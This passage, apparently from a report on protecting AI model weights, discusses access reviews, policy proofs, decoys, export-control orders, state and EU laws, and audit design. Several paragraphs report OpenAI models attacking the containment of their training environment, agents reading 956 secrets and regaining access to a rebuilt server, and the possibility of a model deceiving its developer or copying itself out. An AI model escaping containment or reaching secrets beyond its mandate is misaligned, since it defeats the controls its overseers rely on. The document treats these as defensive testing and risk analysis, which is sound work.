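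A simple count also treats all permissions as equally dangerous. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample, 18.8% of applications held unneeded permissions that could help an attacker gain further ones. Brindle could cut its unused share from 75% to 20% by removing hundreds of trivial permissions while keeping the one that lets an engineer start jobs as the training program. The number of effective readers wouldn't fall, so tracking it would show that the dangerous access remained.

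Brindle has to measure time to revoke with a test, because a closed support ticket only records when somebody believed the job was done. The security team can create a test identity, give it access by each of the usual routes, request the removal of that access, and then try to read a harmless file every minute. Time to revoke is the time from the request until every attempt fails.

### Quarterly reviews by people

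Many organisations look for excess access with a manual access review, in which each manager receives a list of staff permissions and confirms or removes each one. A Brindle manager who has twelve staff with 20 permissions each would have to make 240 decisions, and finishing in an hour would allow 15 seconds for each. Managers receive complaints only when they wrongly remove a permission, so they have a strong incentive to approve the list without really considering it.

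The evidence for rubber-stamping is mostly indirect. In the review at the investment bank Sinclair and colleagues studied, some employees didn't recognise programs they used daily, and nobody can sensibly judge a permission they can't identify. The review still removed a large share of permissions, so a review can achieve a lot even in poor conditions.

Brindle can measure rubber-stamping in its access reviews by planting errors. Before a review, the security team adds 20 permissions that nobody on the lists should have, each to an empty folder. If managers remove 8 of them, the review catches roughly 40% of such errors. Twenty is a small sample, but it would easily distinguish a manager who reads the list from one who doesn't.

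The gap between reviews matters as much as their quality. A fault that arises at a random moment between reviews 90 days apart lasts 45 days on average before the next one. That assumes the next review catches it. If each review catches a share *q* of the faults, and *T* is the time between reviews, the average life of a fault is:

T/2 + T × (1 − q)/q

With *q* at 40%, this comes to 45 + 135 = 180 days. Monthly reviews of the same quality would cut it to 60 days, but managers doing three times as many reviews will probably do each one less carefully.

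Periodic reviews can miss short-lived faults. The wrong setting that gave a Treasury employee write access lasted about a day, so a quarterly snapshot taken on a random date had roughly a 1% chance of catching it. The opening in the Homeland Security network lasted 57 days, so the same kind of snapshot had about a 63% chance. Shen notes that Capital One found its breach four months after the original misconfiguration. A quarterly review would have fallen within that period and could have caught the fault if the reviewers had known what to look for.

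Even a daily check leaves a fault open for 12 hours on average, which is long enough to copy a whole checkpoint over a fast connection. Periodic reviews make it less likely that an attacker finds a fault before it is fixed, but to stop an attacker who is already waiting for one, a developer has to check each change before it takes effect.

### How many permissions to sample

A company with a hundred thousand permissions may prefer to check a random sample. If a share *p* of permissions are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence of finding at least one fault, that chance has to be 5% or less:

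n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of permissions are faulty, a random sample needs 299 permissions to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty one. If 0.1% are faulty, it needs 2,995. The required sample size is approximately 3 divided by the fraction of permissions that are faulty.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. A reviewer who spots only one in ten needs to sample 2,995 permissions even when 1% are faulty, because each permission she checks has only a 0.1% chance of containing a fault that she notices. Finding one fault also leaves the others in place. Sampling is useful for estimating how well Brindle manages permissions in general, but it does little to protect the weights, since one folder open to all staff among thousands of harmless settings is enough to lose them.

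At Brindle's size, sampling saves little work. If exactly one of its 1,200 permissions is faulty, a reviewer has to check 1,140 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. She might as well check them all, preferably with software.

### Comparing settings with a declared baseline

Many engineering teams keep their intended settings in a set of files, called a baseline, and use software to apply them. Other software can then compare the live settings with the files every hour and either report any difference or change the setting back. If Brindle's baseline closes the checkpoint folder to "all staff" and an engineer gives that group access at 2 pm, the software removes the access by 3 pm without anyone having to check.

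Automatic correction can also undo an emergency fix. Brindle would do better to have the software remove unintended access to the weights immediately and only report other differences between intended and actual access.

The comparison covers only what the baseline describes. A storage account that a researcher creates by hand has no baseline, so the software should report any resource without one. The comparison also misses signed links like the one at Microsoft, because they don't appear in the settings.

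Access can also grow without anyone editing a setting. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe a wildcard that grants all 106 actions in Amazon's file storage service. If Amazon adds a 107th action, everyone with that wildcard can use it immediately, but the comparison shows no difference because the setting's text hasn't changed. Brindle therefore has to compare the permissions a setting grants as well as its text.

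When there is no record of intended access, some research tools infer a baseline from other data. Shen describes Bazz, which uses one table of who can open what and another of group membership. It assumes that members of a group should have the same access and reports exceptions, ranking them as most suspicious when only a few members of a large group differ. EnCore infers rules from other configuration files and from the machine itself. For example, it can infer that the account named in a database's settings should also own the data folder, then flag a machine where a different account owns it. However, administrators have to write templates for the kinds of rules EnCore looks for, and both tools will treat a widespread mistake as normal.

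### Proving what a policy allows

Formal tools can analyze every possible access request at once. Suppose Brindle's storage has two rules. One lets the training team read files whose names begin with "checkpoints/". The other, written so that suppliers could open a checklist, lets any account read files whose names begin with "check". Each rule looks harmless on its own, but the second also lets any account read the checkpoints.

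A formal tool translates them into a formula about a request *r*:

allowed(r) = (r matches rule 1 or rule 2) and r matches no rule that denies access

It then passes a question to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there aren't any. Brindle asks whether the rules allow any request from outside the training team for a file whose path begins with "checkpoints/". The solver finds one, in which a supplier's account reads the best checkpoint. Brindle changes "check" to "checklist" in the second rule and asks again, and the solver proves that no such request exists. An ordinary test could have missed the problem, because someone would have had to think of trying that file from a supplier's account.

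Amazon Web Services built this method into IAM Access Analyzer, its tool for analyzing access policies in its cloud. The customer chooses a boundary, such as the company's accounts, and the tool reports stored data and other resources that someone outside the boundary could reach. Yeboah-Duako and Datta object that such tools examine permissions already in force, so they catch an excess only after somebody has granted it. That criticism is fair for the original tool, but since 2023 Amazon has also offered checks on proposed policies, including one that detects access the old policy didn't allow.

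A proof covers only the property being checked. If Brindle checks only for access from outside its own accounts, a folder open to all sixty staff passes, because every reader is inside. The solver also analyzes only the policies it receives, so it can't detect the key saved in a shared folder or the engineers who can rewrite a job that is allowed to read checkpoints. Brindle still needs the access graph for those, and can use proofs to make some of the graph's arrows reliable.

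### Decoys

A decoy is a file or secret that nobody has a reason to touch. Brindle could put a file of random numbers among its checkpoints under a convincing name, or leave a key in its secret store that opens nothing and raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Unlike a real checkpoint, a decoy is rarely accessed for innocent reasons, except by backup programs and curious colleagues, so an alarm deserves a prompt look.

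Decoys work best against intruders who are exploring. Suppose 2 of 20 apparent checkpoints are decoys, and a thief picks files at random. If she opens ten of them, the chance that she touches at least one decoy is:

1 − (10 × 9) / (20 × 19) ≈ 76%

If she opens only one, the chance is 10%, and an employee who knows which file he wants will never touch a decoy. Someone who has access to a faulty folder but never opens it won't set off an alarm either. So a decoy can show Brindle that somebody is using a route that shouldn't exist, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that there are no such routes.

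The OpenAI agents that read 956 secrets in July 2026 would very probably have read any decoy secret in the same store. OpenAI's monitoring had already raised an alert by then, so the decoy wouldn't have given the first warning, but it might have helped responders learn sooner that the secret store was affected.

### Tests that try to break a boundary

The most direct way to check an access rule is to try to break it. Brindle could have a program log in every hour as an ordinary new employee and request a checkpoint. If the request succeeds, access is broader than intended, whichever setting caused it. The program also needs to make a request that should succeed, such as opening the staff handbook. Otherwise, when its password expires, every request will fail and Brindle will mistake those failures for evidence that its weights are secure.

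OpenAI does this on a much larger scale, with AI agents as the attackers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced that the company was reducing standing privileges (permissions that identities hold all the time) and removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. The company was also investing in automation that would use its own models to test the environment's boundaries continuously.

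OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the boundaries of the environments where it trains and evaluates new models. The attacks focused on the walls of hardened virtual machines, the separation from the internet, and the separation between tasks that are supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then strengthened its defences and resumed frontier training. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its strongest models were continually testing the containment.

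This is stronger evidence than a settings report that shows no problems, because the agents attack the actual system, including software flaws that don't appear in permission settings. It is also much better for a supervised tester to find a gap like the one OpenAI discovered in September than for an unsupervised agent to.

A week without a successful escape shows only that these agents, with this much computing power, didn't find a way out. A stronger model might find one later. OpenAI is also testing its own defences and deciding what to publish. The boundaries it described are meant to keep models in, so a developer that wants to know whether a contractor can read a checkpoint has to state that as a separate boundary and attack it too.

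The testers also need monitoring. An agent with permission to attack the research environment is a dangerous identity, so it should start with no more access than the attacker it imitates.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Time to revoke is simple enough for one employee but harder for a class of people, such as everyone who works for a contractor that has just been hacked. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an unusually difficult version of this problem.

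On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it, including those on Anthropic's own staff. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of the company's staff are foreign nationals. The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards and had not accused Anthropic of losing control of its permissions or its weights.

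Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

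*A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. So Anthropic may have had some warning of a possible shutdown, though not necessarily of one that depended on nationality.

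Anthropic could evidently turn off a model for everyone within hours, even though this involved other companies. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud unit had received a request to revoke access for "all users in all regions". But Anthropic couldn't single out the people the order covered. Calling that a failure of access management would be harsh, since few online services have any reason to ask for their customers' nationality, and Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

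The staff should have been easier to identify, because an employer normally has records of its employees' right to work. Anthropic did not explain in either of its statements how it removed their access, how long this took, or whether the removal affected engineers who could read the weights. The order is therefore good evidence about shutting down a service, but it provides almost none about removing insiders' access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter applied controls to the models themselves and to remote access to them. Earlier US rules had focused on weights.

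### What counts as the same model

The order also raised the question of which files a model's name refers to, which a list of copies has to specify. Some organisations that had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept using it after the shutdown. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* cites Bloomberg's reporting that Cisco and the security company Dragos were among them, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join the programme, learned that it wouldn't get access. It wasn't clear how Anthropic was deciding each case. The preview may have been outside the order, because Axios describes the letter as covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

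Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but, as Mayer Brown notes, it didn't address exemptions for Fable 5. For the next four days, a foreign engineer could apparently work with Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. A permission system can enforce that difference for people who send prompts, but the difference makes little sense for somebody who reads the weights. A developer's list should therefore connect each product name to the checkpoints behind it, so that an order about either one can be applied to both.

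Indirect access is even harder to measure. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies that use such models, warns that the controls could extend to employees, contractors and affiliates who reach a model through internal tools or autonomous agents. A person removed from the list of users can still reach the model through an agent that forwards their requests.

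Brindle can rehearse this with a smaller class. Suppose it removes access for the six staff of an outside testing firm, who have six accounts, nine agents and four scheduled jobs, and know three shared keys. Closing the accounts takes ten minutes. Stopping the agents and jobs takes two hours, because some of them have no listed owner. Replacing the keys takes two days, because forty other programs use them and each needs a new one. Brindle's time to revoke is therefore two days, nearly all of it due to the shared keys.

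The rehearsal also shows that Brindle should already have recorded the employer behind every account, the person responsible for every agent and job, and everyone who has seen each shared key. Nationality is more delicate, because collecting it from every customer would intrude on their privacy and create another sensitive database to protect.

### Misuse of access that was properly granted

If Brindle does all this well, its eight intended readers will also be its only effective readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of an account, the yearly chance of at least one such event falls from about 21% with twenty-three readers to about 8% with eight. The remaining 8% comes entirely from people and programs that are supposed to have access, so a comparison of intended and actual access will show no differences on the day that one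 of them copies a checkpoint.

Linwei Ding had access to the confidential Google material he copied, and Jack Teixeira's job required an account on the networks he leaked from. Comparing their intended and actual access would probably have found little wrong unless someone had defined intended access much more narrowly, by the documents each man needed for his work.

The list of intended readers may be too long, and measuring drift won't reveal this. If a company intends 300 people to be able to read its weights and finds that exactly those 300 can, it has no drift, even if some of them don't need access. Managers and researchers have to compare the list with what people need for their work, which involves arguments about convenience that an automated comparison of intended and actual access avoids.

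Drift checks also cover only the access that exists now. If Tomas copied a checkpoint to a portable drive in April and Brindle removed his permission in May, the June report won't reveal the copy. Whenever Brindle closes an unintended route, it should check the logs for the whole time the route was open to see who used it. For the shared folder, this means finding out when somebody first saved the key there, then checking every read anyone made with the key.

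A lab that records a purpose for each permission can catch some misuse by approved readers. If Tomas has access for an evaluation that ended in March, a read in May is suspicious even though the system allowed it. This check won't catch someone who steals a checkpoint while still working on the evaluation. For that, Brindle would have to rely on its second approver, its egress limit and whoever reads its alerts.

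## Legal duties and independent audits of access

If Brindle finds that twenty-three identities can read its best checkpoint when it intended only eight, it doesn't have to tell anyone. A company with sixty staff probably earns too little for the main duties in the new US state AI laws to apply. Larger developers have to describe how they protect their weights and follow that description, but the state laws let them decide how many people get access. Illinois is the only state that will require an outside audit, starting in 2028.

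### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

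New York repeated this clause when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Illinois followed in July with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also requires a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state passed the act despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

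The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. Their developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still obey the Act, but can do so another way.

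| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit from January 2028 | In use, with enforcement of the Act since August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models in New York | The same | Signatories with "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
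| Publication | Framework, and a report with each new model | The same, in more detail | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to limit risk |
| Report of stolen weights | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within 5 days, with no injury needed |
| Who can check | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General and an outside auditor | EU AI Office |
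| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The number of training operations is a crude test of which models the state laws should cover. If a developer learns to train equally capable models with less computing power, its new models could fall outside those laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

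### Promises that developers write for themselves

The state laws bind a company mostly through its own framework, because it can be fined for breaking it. Suppose Brindle grows large enough for these laws to apply. If Brindle promises in its framework that at most twelve identities can reach its best checkpoint by any route, a thirteenth is a violation. If it promises "appropriate access controls", it's hard to say what would count as a violation, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law.

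New York is better placed to deal with vagueness because its new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can write rules and ask for more reporting. Another bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

All three states also ban materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If Brindle wrote that only eight identities could read a checkpoint, without looking for indirect routes, a court might have to decide whether the statement was reasonable. The ban gives companies a reason to measure effective access before they publish a number, or to avoid publishing one.

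The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. The state laws don't define it, and the public can use a model such as Fable 5 as a service while its weights stay private. The natural reading is that the clause protects any weights the developer hasn't published. The EU code is clearer, because its protections last until the developer makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them.

### Thefts that no state has to hear about

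In all three states, unauthorized access to weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service that copies a checkpoint doesn't immediately injure anyone, and if somebody misuses the model years later, investigators may never connect it to the theft. A few thefts would be reportable for other reasons, for example if a model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. But if an employee took the weights on a portable drive, the developer would probably have no duty under these laws to tell the state until the theft led to an injury or death.

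The EU code has no such condition. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including exfiltration of its weights, within five days, even if they only have a reasonable suspicion of one. This rule is much better, because the best time to respond to a theft is before anyone has used the copy. But the five days start only when the company becomes aware that its model is involved, so a company that doesn't monitor its weights will rarely have anything to report.

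Employees might fill some of the gap by reporting problems. California bars developers from retaliating against staff who report certain dangers or violations, but the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That presumably includes security engineers, but a researcher who happens to find an open checkpoint folder may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

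### The access rules in the EU code

The EU code comes closest to regulating access itself. Signatories keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. They authorise only the people and software that need access, and check those authorisations at least every six months. They also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface.

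These rules are sensible, and the registry would have helped OpenAI find its forgotten checkpoint sooner in July 2026 if somebody had entered the checkpoint in it. The six-monthly check is weaker, because even a perfect one would leave a fault open for three months on average. A signatory could also do the check by reviewing only the list of authorised readers, which can miss other identities with access. Brindle's list looked fine while fifteen other identities could get in.

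Signatories must also say which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. The code's examples of insiders include senior managers, senior researchers and AI models. By contrast, Anthropic's May 2025 standard did not cover employees who can get access to weights. Anthropic may well satisfy the code through other measures, such as two-party approval, but it would have to explain to the AI Office how those measures protect against these employees.

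Signatories to the code can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and they can phase measures in as their models become more capable. They need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and few companies will want to say that it is.

The AI Office sees more than the public does. For each model, signatories send the office a report on their security measures, including how far these match guidance such as RAND's, and they can't redact it for commercial reasons. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that since 2 August 2026 the office can also demand documents, obtain access to models and fine developers, though it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Testing a model shows how it behaves but not who can copy it, so to check permissions the office would do better to ask for the registry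 and the results of the latest access check.

### Proposals for compulsory audits

Congress has not settled what legal duties and audits to impose. In July 2026 the Great American AI Act was a bipartisan discussion draft from two federal legislators. DLA Piper (2026) reports that it would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) describes a federal bill that would outlaw some AI systems. That bill had not become law by early December.

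The most detailed audit proposal is New York State Senate bill *S. 10373* (May 2026). It would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether it had followed its framework and whether its redactions were justified. From 2029, the verifier would need state accreditation. This would help with a weakness in Illinois's system. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial stake in the developer or being paid based on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year.

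### What the framework scores measure

These laws rely heavily on frameworks, so it matters how much companies promise in them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded a supporting quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

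Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to an impossible standard.

The security criteria come under "containment measures", meaning controls that prevent someone from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. These belong to a broader category, risk treatment, where the median score was 21%. That category also includes safeguards against misuse, so the median doesn't measure security alone. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, a more useful result for assessing access.

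The low scores are good evidence that the published commitments were vague. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, which make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The scores are weak evidence of what companies actually do, because a developer could protect its weights well and publish little about it, or publish detailed rules that its engineers ignore. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since revised its policy.

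### What an ordinary security certificate covers

Developers can also point to general security certifications, such as the widely used ISO 27001 and SOC 2. For ISO 27001, an outside body checks that a company has a working system for managing security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls and reviews them. For a SOC 2 report, accountants examine the controls that a company says it has. In a Type 1 report they assess the design of those controls on a single date, and in a Type 2 report they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

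Brindle could do well in both even with twenty-three readers. Its control might require a manager to approve each reader of the checkpoint store and review the list every quarter. The auditor takes the list of eight readers, finds eight approvals and four signed reviews, and records no problem. This test gives her no reason to examine the job scheduler or the key in the shared folder. Brindle might also have limited the certificate to the service its customers use, in which case she would never look at the research machines.

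Certification is still useful because the checks tend to find accounts left open after employees leave, as the federal audits did, and logins without multi-factor authentication. But the CIA network from which hacking tools were stolen had also passed certification. A customer who wants to know how many people can access the weights needs an audit that specifically counts them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

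Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. METR's formal position is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

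None of these terms makes internal permissions part of the evaluators' job. Employee-level access may not help much, because an ordinary employee at Brindle can't see who else can read the checkpoint store. A bank examiner can demand access records by law, whereas METR depends on what Anthropic agrees to show it. At OpenAI, whether evaluators can check permissions depends on each organisation's scope, and a narrow scope can leave out the most important part, as it did in the outside review of the July incident.

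Extending these agreements to cover permissions would take fairly little extra work, since the evaluators already have inside access. They would probably need help from specialists in cloud permissions, because reviewing permissions takes different skills from testing models.

### How to audit access to weights

An access audit should measure how far actual access to every copy of the weights differs from intended access. Illinois entitles auditors to all "materials" they reasonably need. That term clearly includes documents, but it may not include the live systems, which this audit also requires.

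The auditor first asks for the registry of copies, the list of intended readers with their purposes and end dates, and a year's record of exceptions and permission changes. She also needs raw exports from the storage, job scheduler, secret store and code repository, because a diagram from the security team shows only the routes the team knows about. Personnel and contractor records let her match accounts to people. She watches an employee produce the exports and compares some entries with the live system, so that it is hard to give her an edited file.

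The auditor examines every copy of the weights, every program that can read a copy, and every identity with a route to either. For the company's other permissions, a sample is enough. She also picks twelve random dates from the past year and has the company reconstruct who could reach the weights on each, which can reveal faults the company corrected before her visit. Twelve dates give her about an 88% chance of catching a fault that lasted sixty days. If the records are too poor to reconstruct access on those dates, that is itself a serious finding.

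She then runs live tests, which only two or three people at the company know about in advance:

- She logs in as a new employee, and then as a contractor, and tries to open a checkpoint.
- She makes a harmless edit to a program that reads weights, to see whether anyone else has to approve it.
- She requests access with a poor reason, to see whether the approver refuses.
- She sends a checkpoint-sized file of random numbers to an unapproved destination, and records how much gets out before somebody stops it.
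- She has the company revoke a test identity's access, and times how long it keeps working.

None of these tests requires real weights. When a test involves trying to open a checkpoint, the company can substitute a dummy file with the same permissions.

A full audit is laborious, so once a year, as in Illinois, seems about right. The live tests are quick enough to repeat every quarter on unannounced dates. A developer should also repeat the relevant parts of the audit after a major change, such as a new data centre or a rebuilt system. OpenAI's agents regained access to its rebuilt package server within about a day, so an audit from the week before would not have helped.

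### A summary that doesn't help a thief

The public needs enough detail to judge the company, while a thief would like to know where to start. Most findings divide quite easily:

| Subject | Public summary | Full report only |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What the auditor examined and what the company left out | Names and locations of systems |
| Readers | Intended and effective readers, in bands such as 11 to 50 | The identities and their routes |
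| Live tests | How many the company passed and failed | How each failure happened |
| Outgoing data | Whether staff stopped the test transfer in time | The egress limit and alert settings |
| Repairs | Serious findings, and how many remain open | What the open findings are |

An attacker gains little from knowing that between 11 and 50 identities can read the weights, but gains a lot from knowing the egress limit, because they could steal the weights slowly while staying just below it.

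Illinois requires the company to publish a high-level summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. That may not be enough time to replace a key that forty programs use. Letting the company wait until every repair is finished would be worse, because it could avoid publishing by never finishing. It's better to publish on a fixed date and state how many findings remain unresolved, without describing them. The New York bill would have the verifier publish the summary, which is better than letting the company choose what to emphasise.

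### Auditors as extra access

A security chief could reasonably object that an audit brings outsiders into a system whose main problem is that too many people have access. The auditor also ends up with a record of every route to the weights, and few documents would be more useful to a thief. If one firm audits four developers, anyone who breaks into that firm may get the records for all four.

Giving auditors access does create a risk, but a developer can keep it small, because an auditor can check who has permission to read the weights without having that permission herself. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy or remove materials. A developer can also give each auditor a named account that shows only settings and logs and expires when the visit ends. The audit should cover these accounts too.

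If each identity has, as before, a 1% chance per year of being compromised, a rough estimate is that four auditors with two weeks' access add about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly risk. Even if they were ten times as likely to be compromised, they would add only 1.5 points, and the attacker would get a map of who has access rather than the model itself. If the audit leads Brindle to cut its effective readers to the intended eight, its yearly risk falls by about 13 percentage points. An audit that leads to no repairs slightly increases the risk.

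The restrictions also make the audit harder to do well, because an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to check her reasoning or defend an unwelcome finding. The developer could let her keep full working papers on an isolated computer at its offices. The regulator would hold a second key, so that neither the auditor nor the company could open or alter the papers alone.
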